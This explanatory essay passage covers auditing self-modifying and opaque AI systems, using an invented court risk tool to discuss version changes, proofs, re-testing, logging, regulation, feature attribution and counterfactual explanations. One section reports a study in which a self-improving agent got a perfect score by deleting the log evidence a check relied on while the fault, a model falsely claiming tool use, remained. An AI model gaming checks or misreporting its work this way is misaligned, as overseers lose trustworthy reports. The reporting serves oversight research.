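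A complete history can also be overwhelming. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, showed eight engineers and researchers a record of 50 program versions in an existing viewer. One said, "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". A member of the research team had been copying code into ChatGPT to ask about the idea behind it. Their tool, EvoMaestro, starts with an overview of all the versions, describes the strategy behind each, and lets the user compare them before looking at individual lines. In a study with 12 participants, it improved understanding and reduced mental workload compared with the existing viewer.

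That is encouraging evidence that people can follow an evolving program if somebody designs the record for them. But the participants were following and steering a search for better programs, while an auditor would be trying to reconstruct one past decision. Also, a language model writes EvoMaestro's notes on the code, and wrong notes could leave a reader more confident but no more accurate, as happened to the programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested.

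A record of changes is least useful when nobody had a reason for each change. In 1996, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip that could tell two tones apart. His computer made random changes to the layout, kept the variants that did the job best and repeated the process. The final circuit worked, but Thompson could not explain how. Some of its cells had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them. He could inspect the whole layout, but a list of every mutation would have shown only that each surviving variant had scored well.

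An agent's scaffold is easier to understand than that circuit because a model writes each edit in a programming language and usually states its purpose. The weights of the model inside the scaffold are much more like the circuit, because training doesn't record reasons for its changes. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which describes another system that edits only its scaffold, treats human observation as a key safeguard for such systems, but calls observation alone "clearly inadequate" for systems that also update their weights.

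## Does an audit of one version hold for the next?

Suppose that an outside auditor has read version 1 of the invented court tool, run it on all eight possible defendants, and reported that age never tips anybody into the high-risk group. By June the vendor has refitted the formula to newer cases. Version 2 computes

Score = 10 + 30A + 10B + 10C + 10AC

with the same cut-off of 50. As before, A is a missed court date, B is being under 25 and C is having no fixed address. A missed date now adds more by itself and less in combination with having no address. Defendants without a missed date score the same as before, so only four rows of the table need comparing:

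| Defendant with a missed court date | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or over, fixed address | 30, not high | 40, not high |
| Under 25, fixed address | 40, not high | 50, high risk |
| 25 or over, no fixed address | 60, high risk | 60, high risk |
| Under 25, no fixed address | 70, high risk | 70, high risk |

Among people with an address and a missed date, version 2 rates the young as high risk but not older people, so the auditor's finding about age, which was true of version 1, no longer holds.

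The 22-year-old in the running example scores 70 under both versions. A fixed address would lower her score to 40 under version 1, but only to 50 under version 2, which is still high risk. Advice to find a lease would therefore help her only under version 1.

A second round of testing could easily miss this. If the test cases include nobody with both a missed date and a fixed address, every score will match. Random sampling reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If 2% of defendants fit that description, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of including none of them (0.98^100). If half of those people are under 25, an auditor who compares only the printed categories has about a 37% chance of seeing no difference.

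### What a proof could settle

For formulas this small, algebra does better than sampling. Subtracting version 1 from version 2 leaves

10A − 10AC = 10A(1 − C)

which is zero unless A is 1 and C is 0. This proves that the two versions agree on everyone except people with a missed date and a fixed address, whether or not any of them appear in a test set. An auditor's work would be much easier if a system had to produce a proof of this kind before each change to itself.

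Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed such a system on paper. It starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, statements taken as true, about its hardware, its surroundings, its own starting code and its goal. In the standard version, the goal is to maximise the total reward it can expect from the present moment t to the end of its life T:

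u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step and E is the expected value. The search program looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

u(switch now) > u(keep the present code)

and the machine switches only once it has the proof. Keeping the present code includes continuing the search, so the proof also shows that switching now beats waiting for a better replacement. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the search program. It can even replace its goal, provided that the new goal is provably better by the standard of the old one. In a milder variant the > becomes ≥, and the machine makes any change that it can prove will do no harm. That comes close to what an auditor wants to know about version 2.

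The design has limits that more computing power would not remove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would miss some real improvements because it could not prove them. With limited time and memory, it would miss many more. A more immediate practical problem is the lack of suitable axioms. In their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues consider a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps or confuses the agent depends on the language model's training and the task. Nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer, so the researchers settled for benchmark tests.

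A proof that version 2 predicts missed court dates better than version 1 would likewise need axioms about how defendants behave. It would also cover only what the goal includes. If the goal included accurate predictions but not equal treatment of young defendants, the machine might be able to prove that version 2 was an improvement, and would then adopt it.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend on what a program computes rather than on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

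One non-trivial property, whether a program prints "high risk" for at least one defendant, illustrates the reasoning behind the theorem. Suppose a checker could decide this for every program. Take any program P, and write a program Q that first runs P and then, if P finishes, computes the version 1 score and prints the result. Q prints "high risk" for somebody exactly when P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

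The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the subtraction above for one pair. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. In practice, a checker can get around the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know", or a buyer can insist on restricted programs, such as formulas with a fixed number of yes/no inputs.

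Researchers have even proved properties of programs that overwrite their own instructions as they run. Standard proof methods assume that the code in memory stays fixed. In 2007, a team at Yale dropped that assumption and treated instructions as ordinary data, so that a proof could follow the changes a program makes to its own code. They confirmed that the method was sound using Coq, software that checks every step of a proof, and then used the method to certify a series of working programs. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* presents an analyser that automatically extracts facts about how such programs use memory. Its designers proved it correct in Coq and ran it on several of the 2007 examples. Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* verifies a compiler that translates a program into machine code while the program runs,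 and so executes instructions it has just written.

These proofs were possible because people could state in advance what the rewriting had to preserve. All the machine code a just-in-time compiler writes must do what the source program does. But when a language model edits a scaffold to raise a test score, the new version is supposed to behave differently. Somebody has to specify which differences are acceptable before anyone can prove that an edit makes only those. "Age never changes the output" would be a usable specification for the court tool, and checking eight rows would show that version 1 meets it and version 2 does not.

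### Testing again after each change

Where nobody has a proof, developers rely on tests, and a test result can go out of date even if the program stays the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using small programs that must check for permission before they act. (None of these researchers worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine.) Language models repeatedly edited the programs so that they would use fewer resources. The original program checked for permission before every protected action. A typical improved version stored the result and checked again only when the version number on its access token, a digital pass, had changed. Looking up that number used one unit of resources, compared with twelve for a full permission check, and the improved program passed every test.

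The researchers then changed the rules. A permission could now depend on another further up a chain, and withdrawing the upper one did not change the version number on the token. The improved program kept acting on permissions that no longer existed. The original program remained correct because it checked permissions every time.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 48 histories of successive edits. The researchers managed the archives with components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving code. The rule change came after the eighth edit, and every program selected before then had passed the full set of tests. When the system continued to choose programs by their stored scores, it kept an unsafe program through the hundredth edit in 22 of the 48 histories, although all 22 archives contained a correct alternative. In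 one of them, a program from the third edit had a stored score of about 0.108 but would have scored zero on the new tests. The system never selected the correct programs available from the ninth and thirteenth edits.

Re-testing repaired most of the damage. In a matched comparison, Zhang and colleagues updated all the stored scores at the twentieth edit and let the search continue to the sixtieth. None of the 48 selected programs was then unsafe on the main tests, and all completed their permitted work. In the history just described, the update put the program from the thirteenth edit into use before the language model had written any new code. In a related experiment, re-testing only the program that the model would edit next made no difference to safety, because an unsafe program was still in use.

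The new tests also missed some faults. The researchers had prepared a separate set of tests with unfamiliar combinations of events, and 5 of the 48 re-tested programs failed on it. Two failed to complete permitted work, and three acted without permission, compared with 25 of the 48 programs chosen by their old scores. One of the three stored separate answers for two requests, A and B, but only one version number for both. After a change of permissions, checking A updated the number, which made the outdated answer for B look current.

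A cautious operator might prefer to go back to the last version that passed an audit. Zhang and colleagues tried this in the related experiment, which had 72 histories. From each history, they took the most recent program that had passed all the old tests and ran it under the new rules. Twenty of these programs acted without permission, 15 failed in other ways, and 37 were fully correct. So an older version also needs re-testing before it goes back into use.

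A faulty program can stay in service even after the fault is detected. Some systems keep the current program when every proposed replacement fails, even if the current one has also failed. In each of 14 such cases, this rule left the unsafe program running, while switching back to the original program, which was still correct, restored safety. If no version passes, the operator can pause the system until one does. The original was also often a better starting point for repairs. For 42 failed programs, six rounds of editing the failed code left 14 unsafe, while editing the original left one, although most of that difference came from one of the three language models.

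The figure of 22 in 48 does not estimate how often this happens in real systems, because the researchers built the tasks and designed the rule change themselves. They also assumed that the original program and the tests were correct. In simulated customer service for airlines and shops, they did not find that repeated editing made unauthorised actions more frequent. The experiment does establish one way an audit can lapse, and similar cases are easy to imagine. For example, a hospital's tool might rely on a field in the patient record that the hospital later starts using for something else. The tool's answers could then be wrong even though the tool had not changed since the auditor approved it.

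Re-testing also assumes that the program cannot tamper with the test. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues asked it to fix a fault in which the language model claimed to have used a tool when it had not. An automatic check searched the agents' logs for the fault. One agent earned a perfect score after two modifications, but it had removed the evidence the check relied on, and the fault remained. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 and had reduced the problem without cheating. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and report that such cheating was more common when the code was not hidden. An auditor runs a similar risk when judging a system by logs it writes about itself.

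### Keeping the version that decided the case

A usable record of the defendant's March score would include version 1, the cut-off and the data the tool received about her. If the tool were built on a language model, the record would also need to include the prompts and the model's replies, and identify the model's weights.

In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) describes ActiveGraph, software he built that produces such a record as an agent works. It logs every event, such as a rule change, a request to a language model or the model's reply. Most entries identify the event that triggered them, and the software only adds to the log. Anyone who has the log can rebuild the agent's state as it was at any moment by replaying the entries from the start.

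Replaying a run is harder when it involves a language model, because the model may return a different reply to the same request. ActiveGraph therefore reuses the original replies. It looks up each one by a *hash* of the request, a short string that in practice changes if any character of the request changes. In strict mode, the software runs the agent's code again and stops at the first event that differs from the log. In one demonstration, an agent researched three companies for an investor, making 103 model calls and 48 tool calls and producing a log of 671 events. A second run from the recorded replies produced an identical log.

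A user can also copy a run up to a chosen event, change something, and let the copy continue. A defendant's expert could correct a wrong address at the point where it entered the system and see what would have followed. The model would have to answer any request affected by the correction again, so this works only while the same model is still available. Nakajima argues that the design would suit self-improving agents, because a change to an agent's own rules would be logged like any other event, but he has not tested it on one. A replay can reproduce the language model's answers but can't explain why the model gave them.

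A log is also only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. A vendor that regretted its March formula could write a new log from scratch. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a defence against this in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article from 2017. Before the tool decides any cases, the vendor computes

c = H(program, r)

where H is a hash function and r is a long random number. The vendor publishes c, called a *cryptographic commitment*, and keeps the program and r to itself. Outsiders can learn practically nothing about the program from c. Without the random number, a competitor could guess at a formula as short as the court tool's and test each guess against the published value.

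If the defendant challenges her score, a judge can order the vendor to hand over the program and r. Anyone who recomputes c can then tell whether this is the program from March, because the vendor has no practical way to find a different program that gives the same value. Kroll and colleagues add a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the vendor prove that the program behind c produces her score of 70 from her data, without revealing the program. But a vendor can still commit to a bad formula, and a system that edits itself would need a new commitment for each version before that version decided anything.

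### Rules on changing an approved system

Regulators have to decide which changes need a new approval. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, exempts changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan* that the maker has submitted and the FDA has authorised.

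In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for AI software describe the intended modifications, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan might, for example, allow yearly retraining on data from newer patients, as long as error rates for particular groups stay within stated limits. An agent free to edit any part of its scaffold would be hard to fit into such a plan, because its maker could not describe the edits in advance.

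The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", though in many cases the provider can do the assessment itself. Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made once the system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment. The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about airline passenger screening, ruling out criteria that a self-learning system changes without human review.

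Both sets of rules depend heavily on the plan. If the court tool came under such a rule and its vendor had planned a yearly refit of the multipliers, version 2 could go into use as a planned change, even though it makes age decisive for some defendants. To detect this effect, the plan would have to require tests on young people who have missed a court date and have a fixed address.

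## Explanations that score each input

Suppose the vendor has kept version 1 and can rerun it on the defendant's data. If nobody could read the formula, the rerun would confirm her score of 70 without showing where the points came from. *Feature attribution* is meant to show this by giving each input, or feature, a share of the output. An explanation of her score might read "missed court date +30, under 25 +10, no fixed address +20".

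### Fitting a simple model near the case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The method relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave fairly simply around any one case. It needs no access to the model's internals and works in four steps.

1. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with some inputs switched off. In a text it deletes words, and in an image it greys out patches.
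2. It runs the opaque model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum to the results and reports the multipliers as the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

as small as possible. Here f is the opaque model and π is the rule that gives similar copies more weight. L measures how far g's answers are from f's under those weights, and Ω is a penalty for making g complicated.

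The court tool has only eight possible inputs, so its LIME explanation is easy to work out. Let A be a missed court date, B being under 25, and C having no fixed address. If all eight inputs count equally, the best fit is 5 + 30A + 10B + 20C. This gives the defendant 65 points instead of 70, because a plain sum cannot reproduce the 20 points that version 1 adds only when A and C occur together. If nearly all the weight goes to the copies closest to the defendant's case, the multipliers approach 40, 10 and 30. The points for having no fixed address therefore depend on a setting that LIME's user must choose. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful simple explanation if the model is complicated even near the case, and suggest reporting how well the simple model fits.

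### Gradients and heatmaps

Other methods use the *gradient*, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. If the three facts about the defendant could vary smoothly, the gradient at her position would be 40 for A, 10 for B and 30 for C, the same as LIME's multipliers when only the closest copies count.

Because the brightness of a pixel can vary smoothly, unlike a yes/no fact, software can calculate the gradient for every pixel of a scan and colour the pixels accordingly. This produces a *saliency map*, or heatmap. One refinement, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added. Another, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. A third, Grad-CAM, is common in medical imaging. It takes the patterns that a late layer of the network has detected and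 weights each by its effect on the score for a given diagnosis, which produces a coarse patch of colour over part of the scan.

### Sharing out the points

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the defendant's score and a comparison score. The share of input i is its *Shapley value*:

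φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and S is any set of inputs without i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the defendant's values and the others have the comparison person's values. Σ adds the results for every possible S.

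The calculation starts with the comparison person's facts and switches them to the defendant's one at a time. The Shapley value of fact i is the average change in the score when i switches, taken over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the proportion of orders in which exactly the facts in S switch before i.

For C (no fixed address), and a comparison person who has none of the three facts, the calculation has four parts:

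| Facts already switched | Score before C | Score after C | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1/3 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 | 1/6 |
| A | 30 | 60 | 30 | 1/6 |
| A and B | 40 | 70 | 30 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes for C add up to 20. The same calculation gives 30 for A and 10 for B, so the three scores account for all 60 points between the comparison person's 10 and the defendant's 70. A and C split their joint 20 points equally.

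Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one share per input, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. *Local accuracy* means that the comparison score and the shares add up to the model's actual output, here 10 + 30 + 10 + 20 = 70. *Missingness* means that an input absent from the case gets no share. *Consistency* means that if an input contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever the other inputs are, its share is not smaller in the second.

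Each extra input doubles the number of sets, so the amount of computation grows quickly. The software therefore usually estimates the values. One of Lundberg and Lee's methods does this by fitting a weighted sum, much as LIME does, with weights derived from the Shapley formula.

### One defendant, two explanations

The three properties don't determine whom to compare the defendant with. Suppose the vendor picks somebody over 25 who has never missed a court date but, like her, has no fixed address. This person scores 20, so there are 50 points to explain:

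| Comparison person | Their score | A: missed date | B: under 25 | C: no fixed address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| No fixed address only | 20 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

Both rows are correct Shapley values for the same defendant and the same model. In the first, homelessness accounts for a third of the difference, but in the second it accounts for none because both people being compared are homeless. A vendor accused of penalising homeless people could truthfully produce the second row, even though a fixed address would have lowered the defendant's score from 70 to 40.

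In practice, SHAP software often compares a person with the average over a set of background cases. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets the result as an answer to why the output differs from the average, and points out that there may be no actual case with the average output. If the eight kinds of defendant were equally common, the average score would be 35, which none of them receives. The shares would then be 17.5 for A, 5 for B and 12.5 for C. The choice of background cases also changes the question. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) explained a prediction about one older man twice, against the general population and against other older men. The first explanation includes the ways older men differ from everyone else, while the second is about how he differs from other older men.

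When inputs are correlated, there is a further choice: the software can fill in the facts that have not yet switched by treating them as independent, or it can infer them from the facts it already has. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that such choices lead to very different results, and that some versions of the Shapley value give credit to inputs the model never uses. They conclude that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning with so many versions available. In version 1 of the software, for example, age has no effect on who gets the label "high risk". But if young defendants miss more court dates, learning that someone is young raises the expected chance of that label, so a Shapley version that infers missing facts gives age some of the credit. A lawyer looking for age discrimination would need to know which Shapley version the expert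 used.

Someone must also decide whether to explain the score or the label. Age gets 10 points in both rows of the table, and a defendant who saw those points might argue about her youth, which is the mistake the clerk's explanation encouraged. If "high risk" counts as 1 and "not high" as 0, a comparison with someone who has none of the facts gives A and C half each and B nothing. Being under 25 adds 10 points in both version 1 and the refitted version 2 but decides the label only in version 2, so shares of the score can also hide the change between versions.

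### Early tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing explanation methods by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, which should change any faithful explanation of its output. They randomised image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output end, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, even after every layer had been randomised.

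After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, a viewer could still make out a bird in the Integrated Gradients map, but the plus and minus signs no longer matched those in the original map. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which left no real pattern to learn, and some of the maps still looked reasonable. They compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model. When people see an object's outline in a map, they tend to assume the model relied on that object.

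*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the randomisation tests depends on the images and the task. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks designed so that only one object determined the answer. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless everywhere, and a pass on one set of images may not hold for another.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether these methods agree with one another. They applied six, including LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset contained seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants, from which the models learned to predict whether COMPAS had labelled the defendant high or low risk. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes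 ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where in most comparisons fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same rank under both methods.

Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. The gradient gives the defendant's three facts 40, 10 and 30, while the Shapley values against a person with none of them are 30, 10 and 20, and neither result is a mistake. Krishna and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by its input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. In practice, users don't know which method suits their question. Of 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed, 21 said they often ran into disagreements. In a separate survey, 86% of responses described either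 settling disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or not knowing how to settle them. Krishna and colleagues also note that people can manipulate attributions to make a biased model look harmless.

### What the shares cannot tell

A positive share does not necessarily mean that more of that input would raise the score, and a share of zero does not necessarily mean that the input makes no difference, although people often read shares this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that have two properties. Their shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and if the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, each share depends only on its own input's term.

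For example, suppose a model scores people by age alone and gives 40 points at age 22 and 10 at the comparison age of 50. The share for age is 30, whatever the model does at other ages, so it is the same whether the score rises or falls between 22 and 23.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to say whether the output rises or falls as one input increases. Let p be the lowest chance of a correct answer over all the rising models, and q the lowest over all the falling ones. Then

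p + q ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin. The result requires inputs that can take many values and a family of models flexible enough to bend freely, as neural networks can. It doesn't apply to the court tool's three yes/no facts, or to plain weighted sums, where the sign of the multiplier gives the answer.

Real networks might be easier to explain than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, then tested whether each method could show, in individual cases, if it would be better to raise or lower an input and if the output depended on that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

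Medical researchers do draw such conclusions from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival comparison. Bilodeau's team recommends testing the model directly, by changing the input many times and observing the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten pixels, provided that its output cannot change too abruptly. The court tool would need eight runs, but the obstacle for a defendant is usually getting permission to run it.

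### What recent studies find

The tests described so far date from 2018 to 2022 and used models that are now old, but researchers still rely on the same methods. SHAP dominates research on predicting complications of anaesthesia, according to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. The review warns that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between measurements that carry much the same information, such as two indicators of kidney function. A patient's explanation might then list one of them as the main reason when the other would have been equally valid. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that no method can fully avoid this problem. When inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones, so no complete ranking of the inputs can both reflect each model accurately and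 stay the same across them. Retraining a hospital's model could therefore change the main reason given to a patient without changing how accurate its predictions are.

Other tests from 2026 also suggest that these methods work less well when inputs are correlated. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored SHAP and LIME on a scale where random attributions get about 0 and a perfect ranking would get 1. On house prices, SHAP scored 0.626 and LIME 0.711. On wine quality, where the inputs are 11 correlated chemical measurements, they scored 0.290 and 0.313. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features inside a language model. The size of a feature's SHAP value correlated modestly (0.25 to 0.28) with the size of the effect of changing that feature, but SHAP did not reliably show the effect's direction.

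The most common mistake with heatmaps in medical imaging is to assume that a map that falls on the disease is faithful to the model. A network might recognise a tumour from the angle of the scan and still produce a map that covers the tumour. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured location and faithfulness separately in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, using 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. They trained one network normally and another with an added training term that rewarded consistent Grad-CAM maps when the image was flipped or cropped. The map's hottest point fell inside the tumour in 27% of scans for the first network and 36% for the second.

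The maps had not become consistently more faithful. When the researchers restored pixels to a blank image, hottest first, the second network's confidence returned faster (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better). But when they deleted pixels in the same order, its confidence fell more slowly (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better). A third test showed no difference. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, but the hottest point was inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can identify the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the image outside the tumour, so a map that misses the tumour might show more accurately what the model used.

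There is no settled test of faithfulness. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven heatmap methods on a network that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They removed the most highlighted patches first and measured how much confidence the network retained. A lower score suggests that the heatmap found patches the network relied on. When they painted the patches black, the methods in this test scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as removing patches at random (0.355). When they instead made the network ignore the patches, the best two methods scored 0.336, well below random removal at 0.512. The researchers prefer the second test because black patches create images unlike those the network was trained on. Their network was right only 57% of the time, so the methods may rank differently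 on more accurate networks.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several definitions of "faithful" that are not equivalent. One requires only that the shares add up to the change in the output, which SHAP's exact values do by construction. A vendor could truthfully report a perfect result on that definition without showing that the shares would help a patient predict what the model would do if a fact about her changed.

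Many medical studies don't test faithfulness at all. Of the 14 studies in the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, five judged their explanations only by whether they looked plausible. Explanations can fail that test too. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 heatmaps from a conventional 3D network. Only 37 highlighted the slice of the scan that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. Outside medicine, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) repeated the comparison with an edge detector. The edge detector put its strongest point in the right region for 65% of images, while the best explanation method that produced a map for every image did so for 60.5%. The study attributes this to the images it used, but the result shows why a high location score should be compared with a trivial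 method's score.

### Where attribution helps

Defenders of attribution can point to faults it has exposed. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them from the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that wasn't apparent from its high accuracy. Given this lead, a developer can search the data, remove the word and retrain. Even an imperfect attribution is useful here, because the developer can check it.

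The other reply is that the person receiving the explanation should choose the comparison to match their question, as *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) also recommends choosing the comparison cases to fit the question, since people who receive a bad outcome usually want to know what led to it. The defendant wants to know why she is high risk when other people are not, so she might ask for a comparison with the six kinds of defendant who are not. If each kind counts equally, their average score is 25. Hers is 45 points higher, with about 23 points from the missed date, 5 from her age and 17 from having no fixed address.

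With the comparison written down, a judge could at least see that the vendor gave homelessness a zero because it compared the defendant with another homeless person. The new shares still give some weight to her age, which had no effect on the label. Finding out that a fixed address alone would have brought her below 50 would take another run of the model.

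## Counterfactual explanations and readable models

Rerunning a model with one fact changed can produce a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what change to the inputs would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. Their paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gives the example of a lender that tells an applicant it refused her loan because she earned £30,000, and would have granted it at £45,000. She learns how the model's answer depends on her income, but not how the model works inside.

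### Finding the smallest change

Many changes could reverse a decision, so Wachter and colleagues search for a small one. They look for the altered set of facts x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, f is the model and y′ is the output she wants. The squared term penalizes missing that output, and d measures how far the altered data are from the real data. λ sets how much the output matters compared with the distance, and the software raises it until the output is close enough to y′. The search adjusts the data rather than the model's weights, which are what training adjusts.

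They suggest measuring distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each input k, this divides the size of the change by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between a person's value and the median. A £1,000 change in income therefore counts for little if incomes vary widely. Adding up the differences without squaring them also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

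The choice of distance affects which changes a counterfactual explanation proposes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. With an unweighted squared distance, one student needed an earlier grade average of −1.6 and another needed 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the weighted distance, earlier grades stayed the same and exam scores changed by plausible amounts. For both Black students in the example, the explanation also changed their race to white. Nobody can act on that, but it reveals that the model relied on race, which could be a ground for challenge.

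The invented court tool uses yes/no facts, for which the MAD is usually zero because most people share the same answer. A simple substitute is to count how many facts change. The defendant is 22, has missed a court date and has no fixed address:

| Change to her facts | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70, high risk | 70, high risk |
| no missed court date | 30, not high | 30, not high |
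| fixed address | 40, not high | 50, high risk |
| 25 or over | 60, high risk | 60, high risk |
| fixed address and 25 or over | 30, not high | 40, not high |

Under version 1, changing either the missed court date or the address alone would have kept her out of the high-risk group. The missed date matters if the court's record is wrong, since she cannot undo a date she really missed. She can change her address. Being older would have made no difference. Anyone with access to the model can check each of these statements by running it once, which is an advantage over attribution scores.

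### Advice that expires

Suppose the defendant hears about the address in March and signs a lease in May, but the vendor switches to version 2 in June. Her next score is 50, still high risk. The March statement is still true of version 1, so she could use it to contest the March decision. But it failed as advice about the next decision, because under version 2 she would need the lease and would also have to wait three years, until she turned 25.

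Researchers have tried to find counterfactuals that still work after such changes, usually by requiring a bigger change from the person. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires a group of models to give the wanted outcome a minimum average probability. The higher that minimum, the more the person has to change. In the court example, "sign a lease and turn 25" works under both versions, but to follow it in March she would have had to wait three years when the lease alone was enough.

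The guarantees also depend on what kind of change the researchers considered. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested methods on four datasets under eight kinds of model change, and found that a guarantee against small shifts in a model's weights is little evidence of what happens after retraining. A system that edits its own scaffold could also move the cut-off or add an input. A court or lender that has kept the old version could avoid the problem by promising to use it, for a set period, to judge anyone who follows the advice.

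### What a counterfactual leaves out

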